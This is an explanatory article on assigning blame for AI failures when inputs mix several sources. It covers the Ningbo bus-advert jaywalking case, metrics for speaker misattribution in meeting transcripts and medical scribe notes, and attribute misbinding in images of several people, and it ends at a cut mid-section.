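# Attributing AI Failures When One Input Mixes Several Sources

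## What it means to attribute a failure when an input has several sources

Failure attribution means deciding which source, component or step a failure of an AI system belongs to. This is fairly simple when an input has a single source. If one person dictates a sentence and the system writes down a different one, there is only one person whose words it could have mishandled. Many inputs are mixed, however. A meeting recording holds several voices, and a group photograph holds several faces. A video can join a real face to a cloned voice. An AI agent, meaning a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools, reads its user's requests alongside web pages and files that strangers wrote. A party to an input is any person, group or system whose words, likeness, data or actions appear in it. The source of a piece of the input is where that piece came from, such as a speaker, a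 camera, a tool or an image generator. When the system fails, an evaluator has to find out both what went wrong and whose material the system mishandled. The result can easily be misplaced blame, which is when a failure is assigned to a party, component or step that did not produce it.

In 2018, traffic police in the eastern Chinese city of Ningbo used cameras to photograph people crossing on a red light and showed their faces on a large public screen. In November the screen showed Dong Mingzhu, who chairs the air-conditioner maker Gree Electric, with text saying she had just broken the law. Shen, in *Facial recognition camera catches top businesswoman "jaywalking"*, reported that Dong was not there and that the camera had photographed her face in an advertisement on the side of a bus driving through the intersection. The police admitted the mistake on the social network Weibo on Wednesday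 21 November (Tang, 2018) and deleted the record.

There is some doubt that the camera recognised Dong's face correctly, although the usual account is that it did and that the error was in attributing the jaywalking to her. The screen gave the surname as "Ju", according to Tech in Asia's *Businesswoman in China caught ‘jaywalking’ because her face was on a bus* (2018). Engadget (2018) treated this as a mistake in displaying Dong's own name, while Biometric Update's *Facial recognition system in China mistakes bus ad for jaywalker* took it as a sign that the system had also mistaken her for someone else. If Biometric Update is right, the system made two errors, mistaking an advertisement for a pedestrian and Dong for a stranger called Ju.

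### Four questions about one failure

"Who was to blame for the Ningbo record?" runs together at least four questions, and they have different answers.

Provenance is the record of where each piece of an input came from and any changes made to it along the way. For the face on the screen, that record would run from a photograph of Dong to a printed advertisement, then to a moving bus, then to the police camera. The name beside the face came from a separate source, the identity data the system checked the face against. The camera frame held no record of the earlier steps in the face's history, so the software had to determine from the pixels whether the camera had captured a person or a printed image of one.

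Cause concerns what made the difference to the outcome. This is commonly tested by changing one source or step, holding the rest fixed, and seeing whether the failure goes away. In the Ningbo case, there would have been no record without the advertisement. If the bus had shown a different celebrity, Dong would have been spared, though the other celebrity may well have appeared on the screen instead. There would also have been no record if the system had checked that the face belonged to a living person. An annotator points to the lack of such a check in a note on *Picture of Woman on Side of Bus Shamed for Jaywalking*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. So the advertiser and the designers of the camera system both made a difference, and the test does not by itself rank them.

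Still, few people would hold the advertiser responsible. Responsibility, meaning who should answer for a failure, requires more than causation. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds foreseeability, so that a party answers for a harm if it contributed to the harm and a reasonably informed actor in its role should have anticipated it. A company that buys advertising space on a bus has no reason to expect this to lead to a traffic offence, but whoever points a face-recognition camera at a road should expect it to capture faces in bus advertisements.

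Responsibility for a failure also depends on the job each party was assigned. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) considers a planner, the component that decides what a coding agent will do, which relies on an out-of-date description of a software interface. A later component, the verifier, could have caught the error but lets the result through. The verifier should not be blamed if nobody gave it the job of checking that the interface was current. If the planner got a stale page from a documentation index, responsibility may shift from the planner to the index. By the same reasoning, if a police officer had reviewed the Ningbo pictures before they were displayed, that officer's share of the responsibility would depend on whether the job included checking that there was a pedestrian in them.

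The last step is to decide what type of error to record. Engadget quoted the Ningbo police as saying they had upgraded the technology to "reduce the false recognition rate", which treats the event as a face recognition error. Engadget found it unclear what they could have done about this specific problem, and that doubt is fair. If the software matched Dong's face to Dong's record, the match was correct, and a better matcher would not prevent the same failure with the next bus advertisement. If it matched her to someone called Ju, there was one false match and a further failure that the false recognition rate does not include.

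The AI Incident Database's record of the same event is inconsistent. Its entry lists the police as developer and deployer and Dong as the party harmed. One of its classification schemes, which a machine filled in, gives "AI" as the main cause. Another puts the case under "Robustness", a category for trouble with a system's surroundings or inputs. A note under a third scheme records no harm, because someone identified the mistake, even though the entry lists Dong as harmed.

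These differences affect which repair an engineer would choose. One working only from the police's account would retrain the face matcher, whereas one using the counterfactual test would add a check for living faces. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of 962 incidents in the same database, found that having identifiable responsible parties does not necessarily lead to more accountability, and that the response depends heavily on context, including who suffered the harm. Dong was famous, and the police corrected her record in public. Li reported in *Facial recognition snares China's air con queen Dong Mingzhu for jaywalking* that Gree thanked the police for their hard work. A less famous person might have had more trouble proving the mistake.

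### Three levels of labelling

How much an evaluation can show about the source of a failure depends on what its labels record. For example, a system might be given a photograph of Ana in a red coat and Ben in a blue one, and describe Ana in blue and Ben in red.

Suppose a picture shows Ana in a red coat and Ben in a blue one, and a system swaps the colours. A whole-input label lists two people, a red coat and a blue coat, but not who wears which, so even an accurate label cannot reveal the swap. Any score based only on that list must give the swapped description the same mark as the correct one. Some tests for hallucination, the invention of content by a model, have this form, since they check whether the things a model mentions appear somewhere in the picture. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *InstaBind-Lite*, a test of models that answer questions about images, that such tests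 may treat both an object and its colour as supported even though the colour belongs to a different object.

An evaluator could instead mark the whole description right or wrong. That would record a failure but not identify it as a swap, because a description with two invented colours would also be marked wrong.

Labels for each segment or person give more information. In a recording, a segment might be one stretch of speech; here it is the region of the picture that each person occupies. The evaluator marks the answer about Ana wrong and the answer about Ben wrong, which rules out a system that fails only on Ben. But a system that detected orange and green coats would get the same two marks as one that detected both colours correctly and swapped them between Ana and Ben.

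An evaluator can detect the swap only if the labels record which attribute belongs to whom, such as red to Ana and blue to Ben. The evaluator can then look up whose colour the system returned when asked about Ana. In this kind of error, called misbinding, the system assigns a correctly perceived attribute to the wrong person or object in the same input. These labels take more work to make because someone has to record the attribute of every candidate, not just the person in question. Xu and colleagues use only colours partly because a short list of them lets a simple program trace a wrong answer to its owner, without a second model as judge.

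The Ningbo picture passes at the coarser levels, because the frame did contain a face and the region around the face may have been labeled with the right name. The error was in linking Dong to the act of crossing, when a bus had crossed. Xu and colleagues cite the case to illustrate the stakes but caution that it does not test the kind of model they study.

### The table of target against source

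An evaluator can use link labels to arrange the answers in a table. Each row is a target, the party the question was about, and each column is a source, the party whose attribute the system returned. In an invented example, a system answers 300 questions about coat colour in photographs of Ana, Ben and Chloe, with 100 questions about each person, and their coats are always different colours from one another.

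| Question about | Ana's colour | Ben's colour | Chloe's colour | Nobody's colour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70 | 26 | 1 | 3 | 100 |
| Ben | 24 | 72 | 2 | 2 | 100 |
| Chloe | 3 | 2 | 92 | 3 | 100 |
| Total | 97 | 100 | 95 | 8 | 300 |

Correct answers lie on the diagonal, so accuracy is (70 + 72 + 92) / 300, or 78%. A disaggregated metric gives a separate score for each group, source or error type instead of one average. Here the scores are 70% for Ana, 72% for Ben and 92% for Chloe. The gap arises because 50 of the 66 wrong answers give Ben's colour for Ana or Ana's for Ben. Another 8 also give a colour that someone else in the picture was wearing. The column totals are all close to 100, so each person's colour appears about as often as it should. A tally that ignored who wore each colour would therefore show very little error.

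If Ana's 27 misbound answers and Ben's 26 were moved into the column for nobody's colour, accuracy would still be 78% and each person's score would be unchanged, but the system would have a different fault. It would be naming colours that are not on anyone, so the repair would be to how it reads colour, whereas the original system needed help keeping two people apart. Xu and colleagues draw the same practical lesson from their own error types.

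The table works only if each value belongs to one person. If Ana and Ben both wear red, an evaluator can't tell whose colour the answer "red" is. Some entries also come from luck, since a system that guesses "blue" will sometimes match Ben's coat. The spread of the errors helps an evaluator judge whether the system was guessing. Questions about Ana got Ben's colour 26 times and Chloe's once, which guessing would be unlikely to produce unless Ben's colours were far more common. The table also needs a row for cases where the right answer is nobody, such as a Ningbo camera image of a crossing with no pedestrian in it.

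The layout suits generated pictures as well. Tian, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBind*, gave image generators separate reference pictures of two to four people and asked for a reconstruction of a real photograph of them together. They then compared every generated person (the rows) with every real one (the columns), for face, appearance, pose and expression separately. Each cell holds a degree of similarity, which raises a difficulty that coat colours do not have: two brothers look alike before any model touches them. Tian and colleagues therefore subtract the similarity between the real people and keep the change:

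Δ[i, j] = S_gen[i, j] − S_gt[i, j]

Here S_gen[i, j] compares generated person i with real person j, and S_gt[i, j] compares real person i with real person j. If the real brothers score 0.50 against each other, and the generated elder brother scores 0.55 against the real younger brother, only the 0.05 difference counts as confusion.

Thresholds fitted to human judgements divide the cells into matches and non-matches, and the resulting patterns define four kinds of failure. In a swap, no row or column has more than one match, and at least one match is off the diagonal. In dominance, a single column matches every row because one person's look has spread to everybody. In blending, a row has two or more matches because a generated person resembles several real ones. In drift, a generated person resembles neither their own reference nor anyone else's. This is an ordinary loss of quality that involves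 no other person, but a score that only compares each person with their own reference may not distinguish it from a swap.

### Traces, roles and harnesses

An agent's input arrives piece by piece, so an evaluator needs a record of the order. A trace is the full record of an agent's run: messages, reasoning, tool calls and tool results. The evaluator also needs to check the end state. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent may say it has booked a flight, but success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

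Within the trace, each piece of the model's context (the text it reads before replying) has a role, which labels it as system, user, assistant or tool text. System text usually holds the operator's standing instructions, and assistant text is the model's own. Roles show only roughly where text came from. For example, an email fetched by a tool is labeled "tool", whoever wrote it.

A good trace can establish much of an input's provenance and part of a failure's cause. It is only evidence about responsibility, as *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), a position paper on work that people share with AI, argues. Hu and colleagues are more hopeful and want to make responsibility computable, but their own example relies heavily on information from outside the trace. In it, a web-browsing agent typed a misdirected search and then went to an external search engine. They assign responsibility for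 the search to the developer of the agent's search skill, who had set no limits on retrieval, and for the detour to the platform operator, who had not enforced limits on navigation. The log can show both events, but it takes a judgement about duties to say that the developer and the operator owed anyone those limits. Hu and colleagues accept that people have to make and document such judgements before deployment.

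A harness is the software that runs a test, including its tools, time limits and graders (the programs or models that score the result). Anthropic distinguishes it from the scaffold, the software that lets a model act as an agent, and notes that a test of "an agent" is always a test of the model and scaffold together. A fault in the task or the harness can also be recorded as the agent's failure. Anthropic gives an example from an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out on a computer's command line. If a task asks for a script without naming a file path, but the grader looks for the script at one particular path, an agent can do the work and still fail. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that when a frontier model fails the same task on all of many attempts, the task is most often broken.

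## Meeting transcripts: wrong words and wrong speakers

In a meeting transcript, misbinding means putting a correctly heard sentence under the wrong person's name. A system that transcribes meetings has to work out what people said (speech recognition) and who spoke when (diarization). Some systems use a separate component for each task and join the results, while many newer ones use a single model that writes the words, speaker labels and times together. Either way, the reader receives one document, and an error in it can come from either task. Written group chats mostly avoid the problem because the software tracks which account sent each message, but a recording contains only voices.

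Vispute, Mishra and Saxena (2026) point out in *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* that when people keep transcripts as a long-term record, a missing word leaves a gap, whereas a misattributed word can attach a commitment to the wrong person. For example, if a system drops a word from "I'll send the contract on Friday", someone may have to go back to the recording. If it puts the sentence under a colleague's name, the colleague appears to have made a promise.

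### How evaluators count the errors

The standard measure of speech recognition is the word error rate, or WER. The evaluator compares the system's transcript with a correct reference transcript and finds the smallest number of edits that would turn one into the other, a quantity known as the Levenshtein distance. There are three types of edit:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substitutions (one word in place of another), D the number of deletions (words missing from the transcript), I the number of insertions (extra words), and N the number of words in the reference. For meetings, evaluators often sort all the utterances by time and ignore the speaker names, which makes the WER speaker-agnostic.

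Diarization error rate, or DER, ignores the words and counts time instead:

DER = (missed speech + false alarm + speaker confusion) / total speech time in the reference

Missed speech is time when someone spoke and the system marked no speech for them. A false alarm is time the system marked as speech when there was none, and speaker confusion is speech labeled with the wrong speaker. DER is a disaggregated metric when evaluators report these three parts separately, but many results tables give only the sum.

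Neither WER nor DER checks whether the right words are under the right name. For that, evaluators commonly use the concatenated minimum-permutation word error rate, cpWER. von Neumann, Boeddeker and colleagues (2025), in *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition*, define it alongside several related metrics. The evaluator joins together everything each person said, and does the same for everything the system put under each of its labels. Because labels such as "speaker 1" are anonymous, the evaluator considers every one-to-one pairing of labels with people and keeps the pairing that gives the fewest errors:

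cpWER = min over π of [lev(ref_1, hyp_π(1)) + … + lev(ref_K, hyp_π(K))] / N

Here ref_k is everything person k said, hyp_π(k) is the text under the label that pairing π assigns to person k, K is the number of people, and lev is the Levenshtein distance.

cpWER takes no account of when people spoke. Suppose B's only word in a long meeting is a "no" in the first minute, which the system misses, and the system then invents a "no" for B in the fortieth minute. cpWER counts no error. The time-constrained version, tcpWER, does not let two words match if they are further apart than a set tolerance, such as five seconds, so it counts one deletion and one insertion.

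Some metrics try to leave speaker labels out of the score. The optimal reference combination word error rate, ORC-WER, suits systems that write to a few output streams without identifying the speakers. The evaluator assigns each whole reference utterance to the stream that gives the fewest errors overall, so a system that splits an utterance across two streams still gets a worse score. The diarization-invariant DI-cpWER leaves the reference unchanged and changes the speaker labels on the system's segments to minimize the error count. This approximates the cpWER the system would have had with correct speaker labels, so the difference between cpWER and DI-cpWER estimates how many errors the wrong labels caused.

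### One sentence under the wrong name

Suppose A and B have a short meeting. A says "we should ship today", B says "no", A says "fine then", and B says "tests are failing". The system recognises all ten words but attributes the last three to A.

The speaker-agnostic WER is 0 because every word is present and in order. For cpWER, A has three extra words, which count as insertions, and B is missing three, which count as deletions, so the score is 6/10. All six errors come from one wrong speaker label, and moving the last segment to B would remove them, so DI-cpWER is 0.

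The 60% can be misleading because the system assigned only three words in ten to the wrong speaker, and cpWER counted each of them twice. If every word took one second to say and no speech overlapped, DER would be 3/10, all of it speaker confusion. Neither figure measures how the errors changed the meaning. In the transcript, A gives way and then reports the failing tests, while B objects without giving a reason.

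Small changes to the example produce different patterns:

| What the system did | WER | cpWER | ORC-WER | DI-cpWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave "tests are failing" to A | 0 | 6/10 | 0 | 0 |
| Did the same, and merged it with "fine then" into one segment | 0 | 6/10 | 0 | 4/10 |
| Split the last utterance and gave only "are failing" to A | 0 | 4/10 | 2/10 | 0 |
| Swapped the labels of "no" and "fine then" | 0 | 4/10 | 0 | 0 |
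| Wrote "sailing" for "failing", with all labels right | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| Wrote "tests are failing" before "fine then", when A and B were talking at once | 4/10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

DI-cpWER handles the merged segment poorly because no single label fits both people's words. Assigning the segment to B puts three words under the right speaker and two under the wrong one, which leaves four errors. The estimated error from the wrong label falls from 6/10 to 2/10, although a reader would see the same words under the same names as before.

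The last row shows a 40% error rate for a transcript with no errors. When people talk at once, there may be no correct order for their utterances, but a WER that ignores speaker names depends on choosing one. Vispute and colleagues list this among the limits of ordinary WER.

### What the word errors do not reveal

When the system swaps the speaker labels of "no" and "fine then", the four errors are two substitutions, one deletion and one insertion. An engineer who saw only this tally might well conclude that the recogniser had transcribed "no" as "fine", even though it transcribed every word correctly.

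von Neumann and colleagues argue that this problem is general. They distinguish recognition errors, activity errors (speech that the system missed or invented), speaker attribution errors and segmentation errors, where the system splits or merges utterances. Ideally each would leave its own trail. Missed speech would appear as a run of deletions, and a wrong label as insertions for one person and deletions for another. But the Levenshtein distance is the smallest possible count, and one substitution costs less than a deletion plus an insertion. The calculation therefore merges the two wherever it can, and the result looks the same as a misheard word. They conclude that word-level errors alone do not allow anyone to identify the underlying errors reliably, and they decline to classify them automatically.

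They propose instead comparing metrics and then looking at the transcript. A low DI-cpWER with a high cpWER points to wrong speaker labels. A low ORC-WER with a high DI-cpWER points to merged utterances, and the reverse points to split ones. A tcpWER well above the cpWER suggests a problem with timing. In one recording of a dinner party, for example, cpWER was 38.2% and tcpWER was 51.0%, because the system had roughly the right words and the right periods of speech but had put the words in the wrong periods.

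These comparisons show what kind of fault to look for, but a person still has to find it. Their software draws the reference and the system's output along a time axis and joins matching words with lines, so the user can see where a sentence ended up in the output and listen to the audio at that point.

Some experimental evidence supports comparing cpWER with DI-cpWER. When von Neumann and colleagues randomly reassigned speaker labels in transcripts, DI-cpWER did not change, while tcpWER and DER rose with the share of wrong labels. But they describe the difference between cpWER and DI-cpWER as a rough estimate, since one wrong label can have arbitrary effects on the alignment. They also advise against ever ranking systems by DI-cpWER, because a developer could cut the output into single words and have the metric assign the best speaker to each one.

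The argument is convincing for word-level errors taken alone. It does not cover evaluators who have more information, such as segment times or a person's check of each utterance, and the recent tests use both.

### Results from 2026

*MS-BENCH* (He, Zi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven systems on 32.7 hours of recordings, including meetings, podcasts, films and dinner parties, mostly in Chinese and English, with 2 to 14 speakers. The fourth column here is cpWER minus WER, a common but imperfect sign of attribution errors. All figures in the table are percentages or percentage points.

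| System | WER | cpWER | Difference | DER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOSS-Transcribe-Diarize-Pro | 22.49 | 21.95 | −0.54 | 10.96 |
| MOSS-Transcribe-Diarize | 25.02 | 24.94 | −0.08 | 12.74 |
| Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | 27.86 | 29.43 | 1.57 | 17.97 |
| VibeVoice-ASR | 33.11 | 43.41 | 10.30 | 20.19 |
| pyannote + Qwen3-ASR | 34.96 | 43.25 | 8.29 | 17.35 |
| Doubao-ASR 2.0 | 38.20 | 55.37 | 17.17 | 39.52 |
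| SoulX-Transcriber | 39.96 | 49.16 | 9.20 | 19.42 |

VibeVoice-ASR has a lower WER than the combination of pyannote and Qwen3-ASR, but a slightly higher cpWER. That combination has nearly the same DER as Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, but its cpWER is almost 14 points higher. About half of that gap is also in the WER. The rest may come from how a two-part system matches words to speakers, which DER does not measure because it ignores words.

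The differences for the two MOSS systems are negative, which a count of attribution errors can't be. This is probably because of disagreement about the order of overlapping speech, as in the last row of the worked example. Such disagreement can also hide real attribution errors in the other rows, so the difference is more useful as a warning of these errors than as a count of them.

All of the leader's error rates also leave out 15 recordings or parts of recordings, three because the service refused them and 12 because its output had impossible timestamps. The smaller MOSS model had no exclusions.

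He and colleagues also split each system's WER into lexical errors (19.3% to 38.2%) and segmentation errors from missed or falsely detected speech (1.3% to 6.0%). They count every substitution as lexical, which probably makes the lexical share somewhat too large if von Neumann and colleagues are right about how substitutions arise. He and colleagues measure attribution separately, as the share of reference utterances that the system gave to the wrong speaker, so that measure does not depend on sorting word errors by cause.

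Their most useful results come from comparing utterances within the same recording, which keeps the room, microphone and system the same. When other people talked over at least half of an utterance, lexical errors rose by 27 to 39 percentage points and attribution errors by 4 to 19, compared with utterances that nobody talked over. The systems detected most of the overlapping speech, marking someone as speaking for 71–93% of it, but they marked the correct person for only 31–63%.

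A change of speaker had a narrower effect. Attribution errors rose by 1.5 to 4.2 points within half a second of a change, but lexical errors did not change significantly for any system. Across recordings, poor audio was associated with more lexical errors in all seven systems but had little relation to attribution errors. Systems confused two speakers more often when their voices were similar, even where no speech overlapped, though the correlations were modest (0.25 to 0.32). A better microphone might therefore greatly reduce lexical errors without improving attribution much.

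*SoulX-Transcriber* (2026), the technical report on the system in the last row of the table, gives results on the developers' own test recordings, each about five minutes long. Each cell shows WER, then cpWER, in per cent.

| System | Daily conversation | Movies | Podcasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoulX-Transcriber | 6.73 / 7.31 | 5.17 / 20.58 | 7.50 / 19.37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro preview | 29.14 / 36.72 | 10.01 / 21.03 | 23.89 / 27.21 |
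| VibeVoice-ASR | 30.34 / 31.77 | 21.86 / 45.87 | 8.88 / 14.58 |

On movies, SoulX-Transcriber got about one word in twenty wrong, but its cpWER was four times as high as its WER. If each misplaced word counts as two errors, as in the worked example, the 15.4-point difference means that roughly 8 words in 100 were attributed to the wrong speaker. On podcasts, SoulX-Transcriber had the lowest WER and VibeVoice-ASR had the lowest cpWER, so the first would suit someone who needs a searchable text, and the second someone who needs a record of who said what.

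*SoulX-Transcriber* treats cpWER minus WER as a measure of diarization that is independent of transcription errors. But in its own results the difference is negative for three of the five systems on one set of Mandarin meetings, which counts against this. A system with low error rates in that paper had a WER of 40% on MS-Bench, much of it from inserted words. The two sets of results do not contradict each other, because the recordings differ.

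### One identity across several meetings

cpWER allows a fresh pairing of labels and people for every recording. If "speaker 1" is Ana on Monday and Ben on Tuesday, the system can still get a perfect score, although an assistant that searches both transcripts would mix up their promises. Vispute and colleagues therefore use a stricter version, SI-cpWER, which keeps one pairing for the whole collection.

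On dinner-party recordings cut into five-minute pieces, the transcription service ElevenLabs had a cpWER of 44.3%, lower than the 53.8% of ThyVoice, the system that Vispute and colleagues built. When the same pairing of speaker labels with real speakers had to be used for all the pieces, ElevenLabs' error rate rose to 74.2%, while ThyVoice's rose only to 55.2%.

The 30-point rise cannot be attributed to ElevenLabs alone, because the result listed under its name in the table combines two companies' services. ElevenLabs supplied the words and the speaker labels within each piece, and Vispute and colleagues then used PyannoteAI's service to match voices across pieces. They point to a possible problem with this combination. ElevenLabs' output gives one speaker per word and does not mark when people talk at once, so PyannoteAI's service may have built a person's voiceprint, its record of their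 voice, from audio that included someone else.

They ran a near-counterfactual test of this idea on their own system, using 20 office meetings. In both versions the recogniser transcribed the overlapping audio. One version built its voiceprints only from stretches where a single person was talking, and the other also used the overlapping audio. cpWER was almost the same (42.5% against 42.9%), but SI-cpWER rose from 41.4% to 67.8%. The choice of audio for the voiceprints therefore accounted for most of the difference, though the test does not show exactly what went wrong inside the system.

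### Speaker errors in summaries

Many people read only a summary of the transcript. In *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition*, Cornell, Boeddeker and colleagues (2025) reviewed two rounds of a competition in transcribing speech from distant microphones and found that summary quality can depend only weakly on transcript quality. On office meetings, some systems with a tcpWER above 50% produced summaries about as good as those from the best systems, which had a tcpWER of around 11%. They attribute this to large language models' ability to cope with errors.

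This is good evidence that many word errors do no harm downstream, but weaker evidence about speaker names. A language model can often guess a misheard word from the words around it, but those words help little when a sentence makes sense under either speaker's name, as "tests are failing" does. An overall quality score may also barely change when one decision is attributed to the wrong person. Vispute and colleagues leave to future work the question of how often attribution errors change summaries, decisions or task owners.

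Measuring this requires labels that record speaker errors separately. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a scheme for classifying errors in dialogue summaries, has separate categories for swapped or misidentified speakers, for wrong linking, where the summary joins items from the conversation that do not belong together, and for viewpoint distortion, where it states a speaker's claim as fact. In the worked example, "A reported that tests are failing" would be a speaker misattribution. "Tests are failing", with no name, would be a viewpoint distortion, and would mislead readers if B was wrong. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (2025) asks a language model to record the wrong phrase, the wrong speaker and the correct speaker for each error, which is enough to fill in a table of target against source like the one for Ana, Ben and Chloe.

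An evaluator also needs something reliable to compare the summary with, because a judge who sees only the summary cannot tell that the promise in it was someone else's. *OSynth* (2026), a test of meeting understanding, also gives the judge the correct transcript, a correct summary and a list of the people involved. With these, the judge can find a misattribution but cannot tell which component caused it. To find the cause, the evaluator has to check whether the wrong name was already in the system's own transcript, or rerun the summariser on the correct transcript and see whether the error goes away.

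### Speaker errors in medical notes

Doctors increasingly use ambient scribes, systems that listen to an appointment and draft the clinical note. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of the technology, explains how a wrong speaker label can turn a clinician's question into something the patient reported, or a relative's illness into the patient's own. The note may still read naturally, which makes the error hard to notice.

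In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians at one Californian health system who used a commercial scribe. The clinicians reported that one draft assigned a spouse's transplant status to the patient. Another included a discussion of a different patient's chemotherapy orders, which took place when a nurse came into the room. One clinician said that the draft presented the clinician's own diagnosis "as if the patient said it". The interviews show that these errors happen and that clinicians spend time removing them, but not how often the errors occur.

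In *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, Nolan and Burke (2026) report error rates for 12 simulated appointments between medical students and actors playing the patient. A physician transcribed each recording by hand, and a second physician checked the result. Compared with these transcripts, Google's NotebookLM omitted or replaced 3.3% of the words and put 2.2% under the wrong speaker. The number of words under the wrong speaker ranged from 3 in one appointment to 141 in another. On average, 19 word or phrase errors per appointment changed the meaning, compared with 5 errors about whose turn it was. Misheard words, many of them medical terms, were therefore the larger danger in this setting.

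Before the main study, Nolan and Burke tried three tools on two of the recordings. AssemblyAI attributed the fewest words to the wrong speaker, 1.4% compared with 3.6% for NotebookLM, but its word error rate was 10.4%, compared with 4.0% for NotebookLM. They chose NotebookLM because they considered word errors more important for their analysis. AssemblyAI might be a reasonable choice for a study of who promised what.

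NotebookLM omitted or replaced 7.2% of the patients' words but only 1.9% of the students'. The students did three-quarters of the talking, so the overall average was much closer to their rate. *The Multicultural Medical Assistant* (2025) also found lower error rates for doctors than for patients in all three of its datasets. Some of that difference could come from attribution errors, because a language model assigned the speaker labels, and a patient's sentence labeled as the doctor's would count as missing from the patient's speech.

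An interpreter adds another point at which a statement can change. Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, scripted five appointments in Spanish and English with 20 deliberate interpreter errors, and played recordings of them to two commercial scribes. One scribe carried 11 of the errors into its notes and the other carried 12. Errors in interpreting the patient reached the notes far more often (8 and 10 out of 10) than errors in interpreting the clinician (3 and 2 out of 10). One patient said in Spanish that his throat itched. Both notes recorded a burning throat, which was the interpreter's word, but a reader would assume it was the patient's.

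One of the scripted errors is harder to assign. The clinician asked in English about black stools or bright-red blood. The interpreter asked the patient only about the blood, and the patient answered no. Both scribes matched that answer to the clinician's full question and recorded that the patient had denied black stools as well. Correcting either the interpreter's omission or the scribes' mismatch would have prevented the false denial. Rabotin and colleagues counted this as an interpreter error that the scribes carried over, but they accept that others might call it an invention by the scribe. Counting this and similar cases that way lowers the totals from 11 and 12 to 9 and 11.

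The scribes sometimes recovered what the interpreter had left out. When a caregiver said in Spanish that a child wheezed and the interpreter omitted it, one scribe's note included the wheezing and the other's did not. Rabotin and colleagues examined only the finished notes, so they could not tell whether the second scribe had failed to transcribe the Spanish or had transcribed it but used the interpreter's English in the note. The intermediate transcript would have shown whether to repair the transcription or the note-writing.

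## Images of several people: attributes given to the wrong person

A picture of several people raises much the same problem as a meeting recording, but with clothes, faces and actions instead of sentences. A system has to recognise what is in the picture and also track which person each feature belongs to. Researchers call the second task binding, which *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) defines as the ability to tell which features belong to which objects in a scene with several objects.

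People also sometimes assign attributes to the wrong object. Someone who has not attended to each object in turn may see the right colours and shapes but pair them wrongly, for example by seeing a blue circle when the circle was red and the square was blue. Psychologists call this an illusory conjunction. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) suggests that AI models may make the same kind of error because they process all parts of an image in parallel, with no explicit step for picking out one location. The paper distinguishes this error from reporting an object that is not there, which a model can do even if it pairs every attribute with the right object.

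A test that checks only whether the things mentioned are in the picture can miss a swap, such as the one between Ana's and Ben's coats. Xu and colleagues give CHAIR and POPE as examples. CHAIR checks captions for objects that are not in the picture, and POPE checks whether a model knows that an object is present. Ordinary accuracy counts a wrong coat colour as an error, but it gives the same score of zero whether someone else in the picture is wearing that colour or nobody is.

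### Tracing a wrong answer to its owner

Xu and colleagues built InstaBind-Lite to tell these errors apart. It has 524 images containing 529 groups of three to six things of the same kind, such as people, cars or cups, in a clear order. For each of the 1,773 people and objects, they recorded the colour, the position and the neighbours. For people, the colour is that of the clothing on the upper body. They then generated 9,580 questions at four levels:

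| Level | What the model has to do | Example | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go from position to colour | What colour is the first cup from the left? | 1,773 |
| 2 | Go from colour to position | Which position is the green cup in? | 1,773 |
| 3 | Find the target through its neighbour | What colour is the cup just right of the green one? | 2,488 |
| 4 | Check a statement | Is the second cup green? | 3,546 |

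A program compares each answer with the labels. If a wrong answer matches the colour or position of another member of the group, it counts as misbinding. If it matches no member, it counts as an out-of-set answer. Xu and colleagues then calculate three rates:

Misbinding rate = misbound answers / all questions

Share of wrong answers = misbound answers / wrong answers

Adjacent share = misbound answers that match an immediate neighbour / misbound answers

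For example, Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash got about 1,904 of the 9,580 questions wrong. About 555 of those answers were misbound, and about 435 of the 555 matched a neighbour. That gives a misbinding rate of 5.79%, a share of wrong answers of 29.15% and an adjacent share of 78.38%. The results for all seven models, in per cent, were:

| Model | Accuracy | Misbinding rate | Share of wrong answers | Adjacent share | Out-of-set answers |
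|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 81.52 | 9.31 | 50.40 | 84.64 | 7.53 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 80.13 | 5.79 | 29.15 | 78.38 | 9.66 |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.69 | 14.01 | 60.10 | 84.65 | 7.36 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.89 | 13.65 | 56.62 | 82.65 | 7.07 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 72.30 | 18.58 | 67.07 | 76.97 | 6.88 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 71.18 | 18.96 | 65.77 | 80.51 | 7.13 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.37 | 34.01 | 74.54 | 78.70 | 7.89 |

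The top two models, Qwen3-VL-Plus and Gemini, are the only commercial ones, and their accuracy is almost the same. But half of Qwen3-VL-Plus's wrong answers were misbindings, meaning they belonged to something else in the picture, compared with under a third of Gemini's. Gemini more often gave an answer that fitted nothing in the group. The difference in misbinding rates is larger than sampling error would explain, since the 95% confidence intervals are 8.36–10.29% for Qwen3-VL-Plus and 5.02–6.53% for Gemini. Someone choosing a model to pick out the right person or product might therefore prefer Gemini, despite its slightly lower accuracy.

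The weaker models differ mostly in misbinding. Out-of-set answers stay between 6.9% and 7.9% for all five open models, while the misbinding rate ranges from 13.65% to 34.01%.

The misbinding rate depends partly on the form of the questions, and it is most informative when the answer is a colour. When a model gives the wrong position for a green cup, that position nearly always belongs to another cup, so the error counts as misbinding even if the model misread the colours. A wrong "yes" or "no" contains no colour, so an evaluator can trace it only through the colour in the question.

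### How much neighbours matter

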